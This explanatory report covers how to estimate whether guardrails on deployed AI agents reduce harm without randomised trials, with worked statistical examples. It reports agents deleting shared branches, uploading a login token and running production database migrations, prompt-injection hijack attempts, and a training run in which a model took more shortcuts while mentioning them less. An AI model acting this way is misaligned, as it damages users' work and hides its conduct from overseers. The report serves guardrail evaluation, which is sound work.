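# Estimating the effect of a guardrail on deployed AI agents without a randomised trial

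## What does it mean to say that a guardrail worked?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages. Companies that deploy agents often add a guardrail, a check that runs while the agent works and can block an action, warn the agent or ask a person. The most reliable way to find out whether a guardrail reduces harm is a randomised trial, which assigns the guardrail at random. Many companies instead switch it on for everyone at once, or for one group of customers after another, and try to measure its effect later. They then have a quasi-experiment, a study that estimates the effect of a change that nobody assigned at random. Researchers in public health, education and economics often do such studies, and three of their methods also work for agents: interrupted time series, difference-in-differences and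 synthetic control.

### One session and its record

A programmer asks an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches are on the programmer's machine, and others are on a server the team shares. The agent lists the branches on the server, writes a pattern that matches the old ones and issues a command to delete them, although the programmer may have meant only the local copies.

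The case comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts it from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and auto mode is a guardrail for it. A second model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and judges each potentially damaging command before it runs. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, a person has to step in. A separate check scans what the agent reads and adds a warning when a web page or file seems to contain planted instructions. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly defines guardrails as monitors that inspect a proposed action and block it, rewrite it or escalate it before it takes effect.

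A session is one run of an agent on a user's task, from the first request to the end, and the session log is the stored record of it. Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, can export a count whenever a session starts, an event for each prompt, and data on tool activity. A fuller record of the branch case might look like this (the details are invented):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 10:14 to 10:31 |
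| Customer | No. 118 |
| Model version | B |
| Task | "Clean up old branches" |
| Actions | List branches on server; match old names; delete matches |
| Guardrail decision | Deletion blocked |
| Outcome | Agent asked which branches to delete; no incident |

An incident is a session or action that meets a written definition of harm or rule-breaking, which here might be "deletes shared work without a clear request".

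### Two outcomes, one of them missing

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) defines an effect as the difference between what did happen and what would have happened. For a guardrail, the counterfactual is what would have happened in the same session without it, which nobody observes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists three cases inside the company that could each be credited to the guardrail as an incident prevented, including queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Without the guardrail, however, a person might have stopped the command, or the server might have refused it.

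Statisticians define a guardrail's effect on a session using two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the guardrail and Y(0) without it. Each equals 1 if the session contains an incident and 0 if it does not. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0), which equals −1 if the guardrail prevented an incident, 0 if it made no difference, and +1 if it caused one, for instance because a block left a database change half finished. A log can record only one of the two outcomes for a given session. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

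Running the session again does not solve the problem. Repetition does work in Holland's example of a light switch, where you can flick the switch and be fairly sure what the room looks like with the light on and off. This requires that the light behaves the same from one minute to the next and that the first trial doesn't affect the second. Deployed sessions rarely meet either condition. The branches may be gone, the user has learned from the first attempt, and a language model can take different steps given the same request twice.

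Researchers can give the same benchmark tasks to agents with and without a guardrail, but with live customers they see only one set of results. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents completed 72.7% of benchmark tasks without a guardrail and 70.9% with one that gave them feedback on its denials, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

So the aim has to be an average over many sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone could see both outcomes for 10,000 guarded sessions:

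| Kind of session | Y(0) | Y(1) | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident either way | 0 | 0 | 9,983 |
| Guardrail prevents an incident | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Incident either way | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Guardrail brings about an incident | 0 | 1 | 2 |

There would have been 15 incidents without the guardrail, and there are 9 with it, so the average of Y(1) − Y(0) is −6 per 10,000 sessions. The real log shows only the 9, and doesn't identify the two that the guardrail caused. Throughout this report, we estimate this average over the sessions that had the guardrail. Other customers might have gained more or less from it, but the company wants to know whether harm fell where the guardrail was running.

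Y(0) needs to be specified, because "without the guardrail" can mean several things. Auto mode let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Anthropic had collected from real sessions. That is a large improvement over no check at all, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step back from a person who reads every command carefully. Real reviewers seem to be much less careful. In a controlled study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been laxer because they were not working on their own projects. Still, a company that replaces human approval with an automated guardrail should base Y(0) on how its users actually approve commands.

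The size of an effect can also be stated in absolute or relative terms. In the invented table, the absolute effect is 6 fewer incidents per 10,000 sessions, and the relative effect is a 40% reduction. In a deployment with a tenth as many incidents, the same 40% reduction would mean 0.6 fewer per 10,000. The relative effect is more likely to carry over between deployments with different risks, but the company needs the absolute effect to weigh the harm avoided against the guardrail's cost and delay.

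Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The auto mode rate was 3.9 percentage points lower, or 62% lower in relative terms. The 3.9-point difference applies only to flagged sessions, and the difference across all sessions would be far smaller. The 62% is not an estimate of the guardrail's effect, because auto mode was not yet the default and the two groups may have differed in their users and tasks.

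### Why before-and-after fails

The simplest use of a log is to compare the incident rate before the switch with the rate after it. Consider an invented deployment in which incidents per 10,000 sessions follow a straight line for 48 weeks:

incident rate = 20 − 0.25 × week number

After week 24 the company switches on a guardrail that has no effect. The rate keeps falling along the same straight line as before, from 14.0 in week 24 to 13.75 in week 25 and 8.0 in week 48. Yet the average rate is 36% lower over the last 24 weeks (10.9) than over the first 24 (16.9).

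A little algebra shows where the error enters. For any comparison of guarded with unguarded sessions,

observed difference = average effect in the guarded sessions + [average Y(0) in the guarded sessions − average Y(0) in the comparison sessions]

Holland gives a version of this split for an effect that is the same in every case, but it also holds for the average effect over guarded sessions, even if the effect varies. Random assignment makes the bracket zero on average. In the invented series the first term is zero and the bracket is −6.0, so the whole fall is bias. Ten times as many sessions in each week would give the same wrong answer with more apparent precision. A window of four weeks on either side of the switch reduces the bias, giving a fall of 7% instead of 36%, but leaves far fewer incidents to count. Bias can also hide a real effect. If incidents had been rising by 0.25 a week,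 a guardrail that prevented 6 per 10,000 would have seemed to do nothing.

### Five rival explanations

A trend is only one of the things that can fill the bracket. Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley drew up the classic list of rival explanations in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), written for researchers in education. They used the one-group before-and-after study as their "bad example". Five of the explanations on their list matter most for session logs.

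The problem in the invented series is an existing trend, which they discuss under "maturation". Real agent logs show trends too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that human interventions per session among the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December.

Something else may change on the date the guardrail is introduced, such as the model version or a tighter limit on what the agent can reach. This is called "history". Campbell and Stanley give the example of a 1940 study in which students read Nazi propaganda, and France fell while the study was under way.

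It is a form of "selection" when the sessions before a guardrail is introduced differ from the sessions after. For example, Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic suspects that projects also shifted from hobbies to work as people came back from holiday.

Changed detection, or "instrumentation", means that harm is being measured differently, though the amount of harm may be the same. For example, a guardrail may record actions that nobody noticed before. The review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* found a similar recurring worry that programmes had changed how people reported accidents.

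If a company adds a guardrail because it had an unusually bad month, the next month will probably be better anyway. This effect is called regression to the mean. In Campbell and Stanley's artificial data, the average score on a first test was 10, and pupils who scored 7 on it scored 8.5 on the second test with no teaching in between.

Existing trends deserve particular suspicion, because people who are worried enough to introduce a new safety measure tend to make other improvements as well. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call this a rising tide. One of their cases is the second phase of the Safer Patients Initiative, a hospital programme in England. Many measures of care improved in the participating hospitals between 2007 and 2009, but they improved just as much in the comparison hospitals, so a simple before-and-after study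 would have reported the programme as a success.

Chen and colleagues also warn against concluding from equal improvement that the programme was useless. If the comparison hospitals were adopting similar measures of their own, the programme may simply have added little to what everyone was already doing. A software company would face the same ambiguity if its customers without the guardrail were writing their own safety rules.

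### Where a counterfactual can come from

All three methods aim to estimate the missing quantity, the average Y(0) of the guarded sessions. Shadish and colleagues illustrate the choice of comparison with a diet that protects infants who have a rare metabolic disease. Doctors could compare treated infants with similar untreated infants, or with the same infants before the diet began. Neither comparison is a true counterfactual, because the untreated infants are different individuals and the treated infants have grown older since the diet began.

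In an interrupted time series, the analyst fits a trend to the deployment's data from before the switch and projects it forward. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* (Turner, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) describes this projection as a counterfactual when the model of the trend is correct. In the invented deployment, the projection is 13.75 for week 25 and 8.0 for week 48. These match the observed values, so the estimated effect is correctly zero. But if a better AI model had been introduced in week 25, the projection would not have accounted for it, and the analyst would have attributed its effect to the guardrail.

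Difference-in-differences takes the change in the guarded deployment's incident rate and subtracts the change in unguarded deployments over the same weeks. It assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the guardrail. If the rate in unguarded deployments also fell by 6.0 per 10,000, the estimate is again zero. Improvements that reach every customer cancel out, even a model update on the day of the switch, provided that they lower incidents equally everywhere. A change in detection that comes with the guardrail stays in the estimate because it affects only the guarded deployment.

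The comparison group can consist of units that receive the measure later. *Intervening at the Setting Level to Prevent Behavioral Incidents*, a study of a safety programme in residential child care, followed five agencies that began the programme in 2010 and six that began it in 2011. An outside event in 2010 could hardly explain a fall in incidents that appeared in each group only after that group began the programme.

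Synthetic control suits a company with a single guarded deployment and no good match for it. The company weights a set of unguarded deployments so that their combined incident rate closely follows the guarded deployment's rate before the guardrail was switched on. The combined rate after that date is the estimate of what the guarded deployment's rate would have been without the guardrail.

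## What do published evaluations of guardrails on working agents show?

Most of the figures developers publish about guardrails describe how well a guardrail judges individual actions. Very few compare deployed sessions with and without a guardrail. The two evaluations that come closest are a small before-and-after study of a checker called Governor and Anthropic's comparison of Claude Code sessions under auto mode and under manual approval.

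### Error rates and blocked actions

*Persona Guardrail* (2026), a paper on a guardrail in production use, reports a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2%. These rates do not show how much harm the guardrail prevents, because that also depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents propose a million actions and 100 of them are dangerous. A guardrail that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and wrongly allows 2% of dangerous ones will stop 98 dangerous actions and record about 10,100 blocks. If only 10 are dangerous, it will stop about 10 and still record about 10,000 blocks.

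OpenAI's published figures for its coding agent, Codex, have the same gap. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it can work without permission. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The snapshot does not show how many of the 7 denied actions would have done damage, or how many of the 713 approved actions did. The team measured safety on synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the synthetic cases in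 which an agent went too far in carrying out a task.

A benchmark can supply the missing comparison. In *AgentGuard* (2026), Claude Code behaved abnormally in 69.0% of runs without a guardrail and in 26.7% with one. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 33 to 52 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But no company would keep using an agent that went wrong in 69% of sessions, so the 42-point fall can't apply to ordinary work. The relative reduction applies only if real incidents resemble those in the benchmark.

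### Governor's eight days

Deng (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Genome*, studied DunCrew, an agent system that runs on the user's own device. A guardrail called Governor labels each of the agent's steps as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. When the sequence of labels matches one of its rules, Governor adds a warning to the agent's next prompt. For example, after 12 exploratory steps in a row, it adds an instruction to stop and try a completely different approach. Governor cannot block an action, and the agent may ignore the warning.

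Deng switched Governor on for all sessions on 31 March 2026 and compared the four days before with the four days after. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes.)

| | 27–30 March, without Governor | 31 March–3 April, with Governor |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 101 | 246 |
| Successful sessions | 89 | 232 |
| Success rate | 88.1% | 94.3% |
| Average steps | 22.2 | 14.0 |
| Average tokens | 275,000 | 154,000 |

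Deng measured task success and did not count incidents, so the study provides no direct evidence on whether Governor made the agent safer. An agent that deletes a team's shared branches may well complete the clean-up it was working on, and that run would count as both a success and an incident.

Deng's evaluation has some strengths as a study of task success. DunCrew ran on the same language model throughout, and Deng left the system prompt unchanged from 24 March, so neither a model switch nor a new prompt explains the improvement. The choice of days might explain it, because the first window ran from Friday to Monday and the second from Tuesday to Friday, so only the first included a weekend. Sessions also rose from about 25 a day to about 62, although Deng elsewhere puts the rate for a single user at about ten tasks a day. With such a large increase, the user was probably giving the agent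 different work. Easier tasks would raise the success rate and reduce steps and tokens even if Governor had no effect. Deng acknowledges that the tasks and the user's habits may have changed, and that a randomised comparison would be stronger.

Regression to the mean could also account for some of the improvement, because Deng based the rules on 92 sessions recorded before Governor went live, and those sessions may have been unusually bad. As results came in, Deng raised the limit on consecutive exploratory steps from 8 to 12 and switched off a rule against long sessions after finding that they usually succeeded. The 94.3% therefore combines results from several versions of Governor, and it counts sessions that helped to shape the final version as evidence for that version.

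Even with these problems set aside, the result rests on 12 failures before and 14 after. Whether it counts as statistically significant depends on the test:

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pearson's chi-square | 0.047 |
| Fisher's exact test | about 0.07 |
| Chi-square with Yates's correction | about 0.08 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true success rate had stayed the same. Only the first test gives a p-value below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Yates's correction makes the chi-square test more conservative when counts are small. Governor uses this corrected test to check whether its rules are working, but Governor as a whole would not pass it. If one of the 12 early failures had been a success, the Pearson p-value would have been 0.09. All three tests also treat sessions as independent, but sessions on the same day often belong to the same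 project and tend to succeed or fail together.

Some of the paper's counts are hard to reconcile. The averages in the first table imply about 5,700 steps in total, but Deng reports 3,015 for the same 347 sessions. Three exploratory steps in a row occur in 143 sessions, but the rule that fires only after at least eight in a row did so in 146. Deng may have counted steps in more than one way. Until that is clear, the reported reductions in steps and tokens deserve less weight than the success rates.

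### Warnings that only long sessions receive

Deng also splits the sessions after 31 March by whether any rule fired. The 193 sessions with at least one warning succeeded 96.4% of the time, and the 53 without a warning succeeded 86.8% of the time. This gap could arise even if the warnings had no effect, because a rule that needs 12 exploratory steps can fire only in a session that lasts at least 12 steps. An agent that fails at step 5 fails before the rule can fire, so its session is counted in the group without a warning.

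Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* defines immortal time as a stretch of follow-up in which, by design, the outcome cannot occur, and traces the discovery of the bias to the 1970s. For example, patients who receive a transplant must have survived the wait for it. If researchers count the wait as time lived with the transplant, the operation will seem to prolong life even if it does nothing.

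The invented sessions below show how large the bias can be. The guardrail sends a warning at step 12, and the warning has no effect.

| | Sessions | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended before step 12, no warning | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Reached step 12, warning sent | 700 | 672 | 96% |
| All sessions | 1,000 | 912 | 91.2% |

The success rate is 16 percentage points higher in the warned sessions, although all 912 successes would still have happened with the guardrail switched off. Deng's results fit this pattern. The unwarned sessions averaged only 5.6 steps, and Deng notes that their failures came in the first few steps, before any rule could apply. Sessions of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, close to the 98.6% for sessions in which the exploration rule fired.

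The error can also go in the opposite direction. Deng analysed 2,000 public records from another programming agent, SWE-agent, in which successful attempts averaged 16.0 steps and unsuccessful ones 30.1. A useless warning sent late in these sessions would probably seem to cause failure. A company that counts incidents could easily have this problem, because an agent that works for longer has more opportunities to do damage.

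Governor may build the bias into its own settings. After every 50 sessions, it compares the success rates of sessions where a rule fired and sessions where it did not, and tightens the rule if the sessions where it fired did better. If the sessions where it did not fire include some that ended too early for it to do so, Governor could keep tightening a rule that has no effect.

The remedy is to start measuring outcomes at the same point in both groups. For the sessions before 31 March, Deng could have found the step at which each rule would have fired, and compared what happened after that step with what happened after a real warning. In the invented example, both groups would then have a success rate of 96%.

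Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, solve the timing problem differently. They gave 200 agents the same 18 tasks and tested whether agents that opened an unnecessary file were more likely to later act outside their task folder. They counted an agent as exposed only from the moment it opened such a file, and adjusted for how many commands it had already issued. The odds of going outside the folder were 1.96 times higher after an unnecessary file (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). An analyst could treat a guardrail's warnings similarly, counting every step before the first warning as unwarned. This wouldn't remove confounding, since warnings go to agents already behaving oddly.

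### Auto mode against human reviewers

Anthropic's evidence on auto mode is larger and deals with harm more directly. The 1,053 paid testers knew that they were taking part in a study but not what it was measuring, and the planted command never ran. The totals that Anthropic published are enough to set each tester's decision beside auto mode's decision on the same command:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
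|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People and the classifier judged the same commands, so the gap cannot be due to one of them getting harder commands. Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. This is good evidence that auto mode recognises clearly dangerous commands better than people approving one request after another.

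The test still measures detection rather than the reduction in harm, which depends on how often users meet dangerous commands. Every tester met one, whereas real users may go for weeks without meeting any. Real dangerous commands may also be less obvious than the planted ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined from its earlier test on real actions, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to.

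Another of Anthropic's tests shows why the result without the guardrail matters. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tried to hijack Claude Code with malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent models running in auto mode. But with permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Almost all of the protection in this test came from the models, which left very few successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

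### Auto mode in flagged sessions

The comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026 comes closest to what a company would want to learn from its logs. Anthropic used only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 corresponds to damage such as deleting rows from a production database. The rate of unrequested harm at or above that level was 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode, and the difference held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

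However, users chose their own mode. Anthropic has found that newcomers to Claude Code are less likely to give the agent full latitude, so the manual group probably contained more beginners. Anthropic had also told users in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed this advice would have kept manual approval for work where a mistake could reach severity 7. Serious harm would then be more common in manual sessions even if both modes protected users equally well. Selection could also work in the other direction, if people who trusted auto mode gave it larger and riskier tasks.

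According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. When auto mode becomes the default, some of the sessions it covers would otherwise have run without any approval. Comparing auto mode with manual approval does not measure its effect on those sessions.

A separate problem arises because Anthropic compared only flagged sessions. Leaving aside any harm that the pipeline missed,

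harmful sessions per session = share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm

Anthropic published the second factor for each mode but not the first. These invented counts reproduce its percentages exactly:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |
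| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Harmful sessions per million | 63 | 72 |

Here auto mode has 14% more harmful sessions from the same amount of traffic, despite its much lower percentage. In general, the ranking reverses if the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 divided by 2.4). That could happen if the pipeline also flags dangerous attempts that auto mode blocked, since these would add harmless sessions to the denominator. It could also happen because agents work longer without interruption in auto mode, which leaves more activity to flag. If the pipeline flags auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, the true difference is larger than the published one.

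Medical researchers call this a form of selection bias. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* warns against selecting patients based on information that emerges after treatment. One of its examples is a study of knee replacement that included only patients who provided follow-up data 12 months after surgery. A flag likewise appears after the user has chosen a mode, and the mode may affect whether the flag appears.

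Anthropic could solve the denominator problem by publishing, for each mode, the total number of sessions from the same accounts, the number flagged and the number judged harmful. It would also need to grade a random sample of unflagged sessions to check whether the pipeline misses more harm in one mode than the other. Breaking the counts down by the user's experience and by whether the agent had access to production systems would reduce self-selection bias, though not remove it. Monthly counts for each subscription plan would also help, because auto mode became the default on some plans before others.

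The tester study makes it plausible that auto mode prevents more harm than habitual clicking does. The flagged sessions are consistent with that, but they cannot establish whether auto mode reduced harm or by how much.

### Replaying old failures

A company can also replay situations in which its agent previously went wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions in a small replay. It also reports no serious incidents in the several weeks since the model returned to limited internal use, but it gives no incident rates for those weeks or for the model's earlier use.

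A replay is more informative if it also includes runs without the safeguard. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) reports such a replay for a personal collection of documents and scripts that several agents edited every day. The project's records contained 118 agent failures, many of which had led to a new written rule or automatic check. For five of these failures, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi restored the files to their state just before the fix and gave an agent the original task three times without the fix and three times with it.

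The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, completed four of the five tasks. In three of those four, the old failure did not occur in any run, even without the fix. One of those failures was running a command that wiped out unsaved notes, which had led to a guardrail against destructive commands. The agent never attempted the command in the replays, so there was nothing for the guardrail to block. A log from the same period would have shown the guardrail in place and no further losses, and someone comparing the periods before and after it was added would have credited it with preventing them.

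Only one failure recurred without its fix. The agent added a new set of instructions for the agents but did not update the number of such sets stated elsewhere in the documents. This happened in all three runs without the automatic check and in neither of the two completed runs with it. With so few runs, even this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also cautions that the original failures involved other models, and that a reconstructed task may lack whatever triggered the original failure.

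## What should be counted in the session logs?

When an agent tries to delete a team's shared branches, the guardrail may block the command or the server may refuse it. If the command succeeds, a colleague may restore the branches before anyone needs them, or the team may lose a week's work.

An attempted unsafe action is any command that breaks a written rule, whether or not it takes effect. It is a blocked action if the guardrail stops it and a completed unsafe action if it takes effect. Actual harm is the resulting loss, such as lost work or leaked data. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour mixes these categories. One agent attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, which is a completed unsafe action even if nobody misused the token.

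*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's definitions, under which an event is an AI incident only if it leads to harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could. By that standard, the uploaded token may be only a hazard. A company can use a different definition, as long as it keeps the same one before and after the switch.

### Why blocks are not an effect

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company compares two months in which nothing changed except the guardrail:

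| | Without guardrail | With guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Attempted unsafe actions | 40 | 90 |
| Blocked by the guardrail | 0 | 66 |
| Stopped in some other way | 10 | 2 |
| Completed unsafe actions | 30 | 22 |
| Cases of actual harm | 6 | 5 |

The guardrail made 66 correct blocks, but there were only 8 fewer completed unsafe actions and one fewer case of harm. Attempts more than doubled because the agent often tried again after a block. Claude Code requires a person to step in only after repeated blocks, so a single task can produce many blocks. The server would have refused some of the blocked commands even without the guardrail.

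A count of blocked actions has no baseline either, because nothing can be blocked before the guardrail exists. After that, the count rises if a new model makes the agent take more risks and falls if users give the agent safer tasks.

Some logs count a guardrail's successes as incidents. timetobuildbob's *170 Incidents Later* (2026) describes the harm log of Bob, an autonomous programming agent. One of its three detectors counts social media posts that a quality check rejected before publication. A stricter check would therefore add incidents to the log while preventing bad posts from being published.

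The best main outcome is usually the share of sessions with at least one completed unsafe action. It means the same thing with and without a guardrail, and repeated actions within a session don't inflate it. The company should also record actual harm, because a block can itself do damage that a count of unsafe actions would miss, but harm is often too rare to be the main outcome. Counting attempted unsafe actions helps to explain a result. If attempts fall as much as completed actions do, something other than blocking is probably reducing both.

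### The fields a log needs

Ezell and colleagues wrote their list of records for investigators looking for the cause of a single incident. Estimating the guardrail's effect requires much the same information, but for every session, including those without an incident.

| Field | What the analyst needs it for |
|---|---|
| Time, with anonymised user and session identifiers | Placing each session in the rollout and grouping sessions by customer |
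| Versions of the model, system prompt and surrounding code, with a change log | Separating the guardrail from other updates |
| User's request | Comparing tasks before and after |
| Each attempted tool action, with any error | Counting attempts and finding those that failed for other reasons |
| State of the tool before and after | Establishing whether an action took effect |
| Inputs and outputs of every component, including the guardrail | Recovering blocks and warnings |
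| Guardrail version and setting (off, recording only, enforcing) | Knowing which sessions had the guardrail |
| Detector version and its label | Keeping the measurement constant |
| Later reports of harm, with the session identifier | Counting actual harm |

The guardrail's setting, the detector's version and the later harm reports are additions to their list.

A model's name is not enough to identify its version. Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026), in *Toward Agentic Governance*, point out that Claude Code's default name for the Opus model refers to whichever version is current that day. When they gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 the same exchanges from online forums, the rates at which the two models declined to respond differed by 28 percentage points. The gap was 50 points in one forum and 3 in another, so an analyst cannot assume that a new version changes behaviour equally in all kinds of work.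 The system prompt and the code around the model also affected behaviour.

Evidence of harm is often outside the agent's log. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) distinguishes the deployer's logs, which help explain the agent's behaviour, from the tool provider's, which may reveal more about the tool's impacts. In the branch case, the server's records would show whether the branches disappeared and whether anyone restored them. The two sets of records need a shared identifier so that they can be matched. Bob's log links only 19 of its 170 incidents to a session, so nobody could work out what share of guarded sessions went wrong.

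Deletion schedules can remove the logs these counts depend on. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation. This policy makes sense for privacy, but after a few months the remaining sessions are mostly ones that an old detector flagged. A company that plans to evaluate a guardrail should save daily totals and a random sample of complete sessions from before the guardrail is switched on, as far as its agreements with customers allow.

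### Per session or per action?

Even a perfect count of incidents needs a denominator. In this invented case, the guardrail makes sessions shorter:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 8 | −20% |
| Sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| Actions | 50,000 | 25,000 | −50% |
| Incidents per 1,000 sessions | 10 | 8 | −20% |
| Incidents per 1,000 actions | 0.20 | 0.32 | +60% |

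The two rates differ because

incidents per session = incidents per action × actions per session

The first factor rose to 1.6 times its old value and the second fell to half, so their product fell to 0.8 times its old value (1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8). A real log could easily show this pattern. Deng's sessions became shorter after Governor went live, for whatever reason, while auto mode may make sessions longer.

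If the guardrail shortens sessions by stopping pointless exploration, the shorter sessions are part of its effect, and the rate per session is the right one. The rate per action would make the guardrail look worse for removing thousands of harmless steps. But if the guardrail interrupts work so often that users need two sessions for every task, the 1,000 later sessions cover only 500 tasks. The rate per session is then misleading, because it falls by 20% while incidents per 1,000 tasks rise from 10 to 16.

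The safest denominator is one the guardrail cannot change, such as the number of tasks users requested or the number of customers in a given week. The guardrail can change the number of flagged sessions, so that count is less safe. The company should also report completed tasks, because an agent that does nothing has no incidents. If users start to bring different tasks, even a good denominator will not make the periods comparable.

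### When detection changes

Companies often improve their logging when they introduce a guardrail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that true incidents fall from 50 a month to 35, while the share the company notices rises from 40% to 80%. Recorded incidents then rise by 40%, from 20 to 28, even though true incidents fell by 30%.

In Bob's log, a new detector took one type of harm from 0% of recorded incidents to the third most common type, although, according to the post, the agent's behaviour had not changed. People's attention also skews the log. Bob's owner flagged 73% of the infrastructure failures but only 13% of the incidents caused by the agent's own behaviour.

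The remedy is to ignore the old labels and run one detector over the whole series, with the same model version, instructions and threshold for every session. The detector should read only fields that exist in both periods, and it should not read the guardrail's messages, which would reveal the period and might affect the label.

People should then check a random sample of sessions from each period without knowing the period or the detector's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tested whether models recommend products that do not exist, acknowledges that its labelling form showed the model's verdict and that this biased the human labels towards it.

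A frozen detector can still fail if the agent starts to describe its behaviour differently. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

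If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, while the number the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A detector that relied on the model's reasoning would have recorded a decrease. This was a small training run, not a test of a deployed guardrail, and blocking an action does not retrain the model. The result is still a good reason to base incident labels on what the agent did to files, accounts and servers.

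### Shadow mode

A company can separate new detection from new enforcement by first running the guardrail in shadow mode, where it checks each action and records its decision but does not enforce it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers this as a setting called LOG_ONLY, which works for one rule or a whole set, and recommends it for testing a new guardrail on live traffic. If the logging and the detector also start with the shadow period, only enforcement changes on the day the company ends shadow mode.

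In shadow mode, the company can also see what happens after an action that the guardrail would have blocked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guardrail would have blocked 200 actions in four weeks, each in a different session. The company inspects them and finds that 150 were harmless, 30 were unsafe but failed anyway, and 20 were unsafe and completed, 3 of which did real harm. The 200 blocks therefore correspond to about 20 completed unsafe actions that enforcement could have prevented.

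Those 20 still don't measure the guardrail's effect, because after a real block the agent might delete the same files by another route or leave a job half finished. Shadow mode can't show either outcome because it blocks nothing. It also lets dangerous actions through, so a company may prefer to enforce the rules against the worst ones from the start and leave those rules out of the comparison.

### Correcting for detector errors

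Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of sessions, so the frozen detector will usually be a language model, and it will make mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of true incidents that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, and its specificity is one minus that rate. Take a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 0.5% false positive rate, and an invented guardrail that halves a true incident rate of 0.2%:

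| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| True incidents | 200 | 100 |
| True incidents flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 499 | 500 |
| All flagged sessions | 679 | 590 |

Flagged sessions fall by only 13%, far below the true relative fall, because almost three quarters of the flags in the first period are false alarms, which the guardrail does not reduce. The absolute fall of 89 sessions is close to the true fall of 100.

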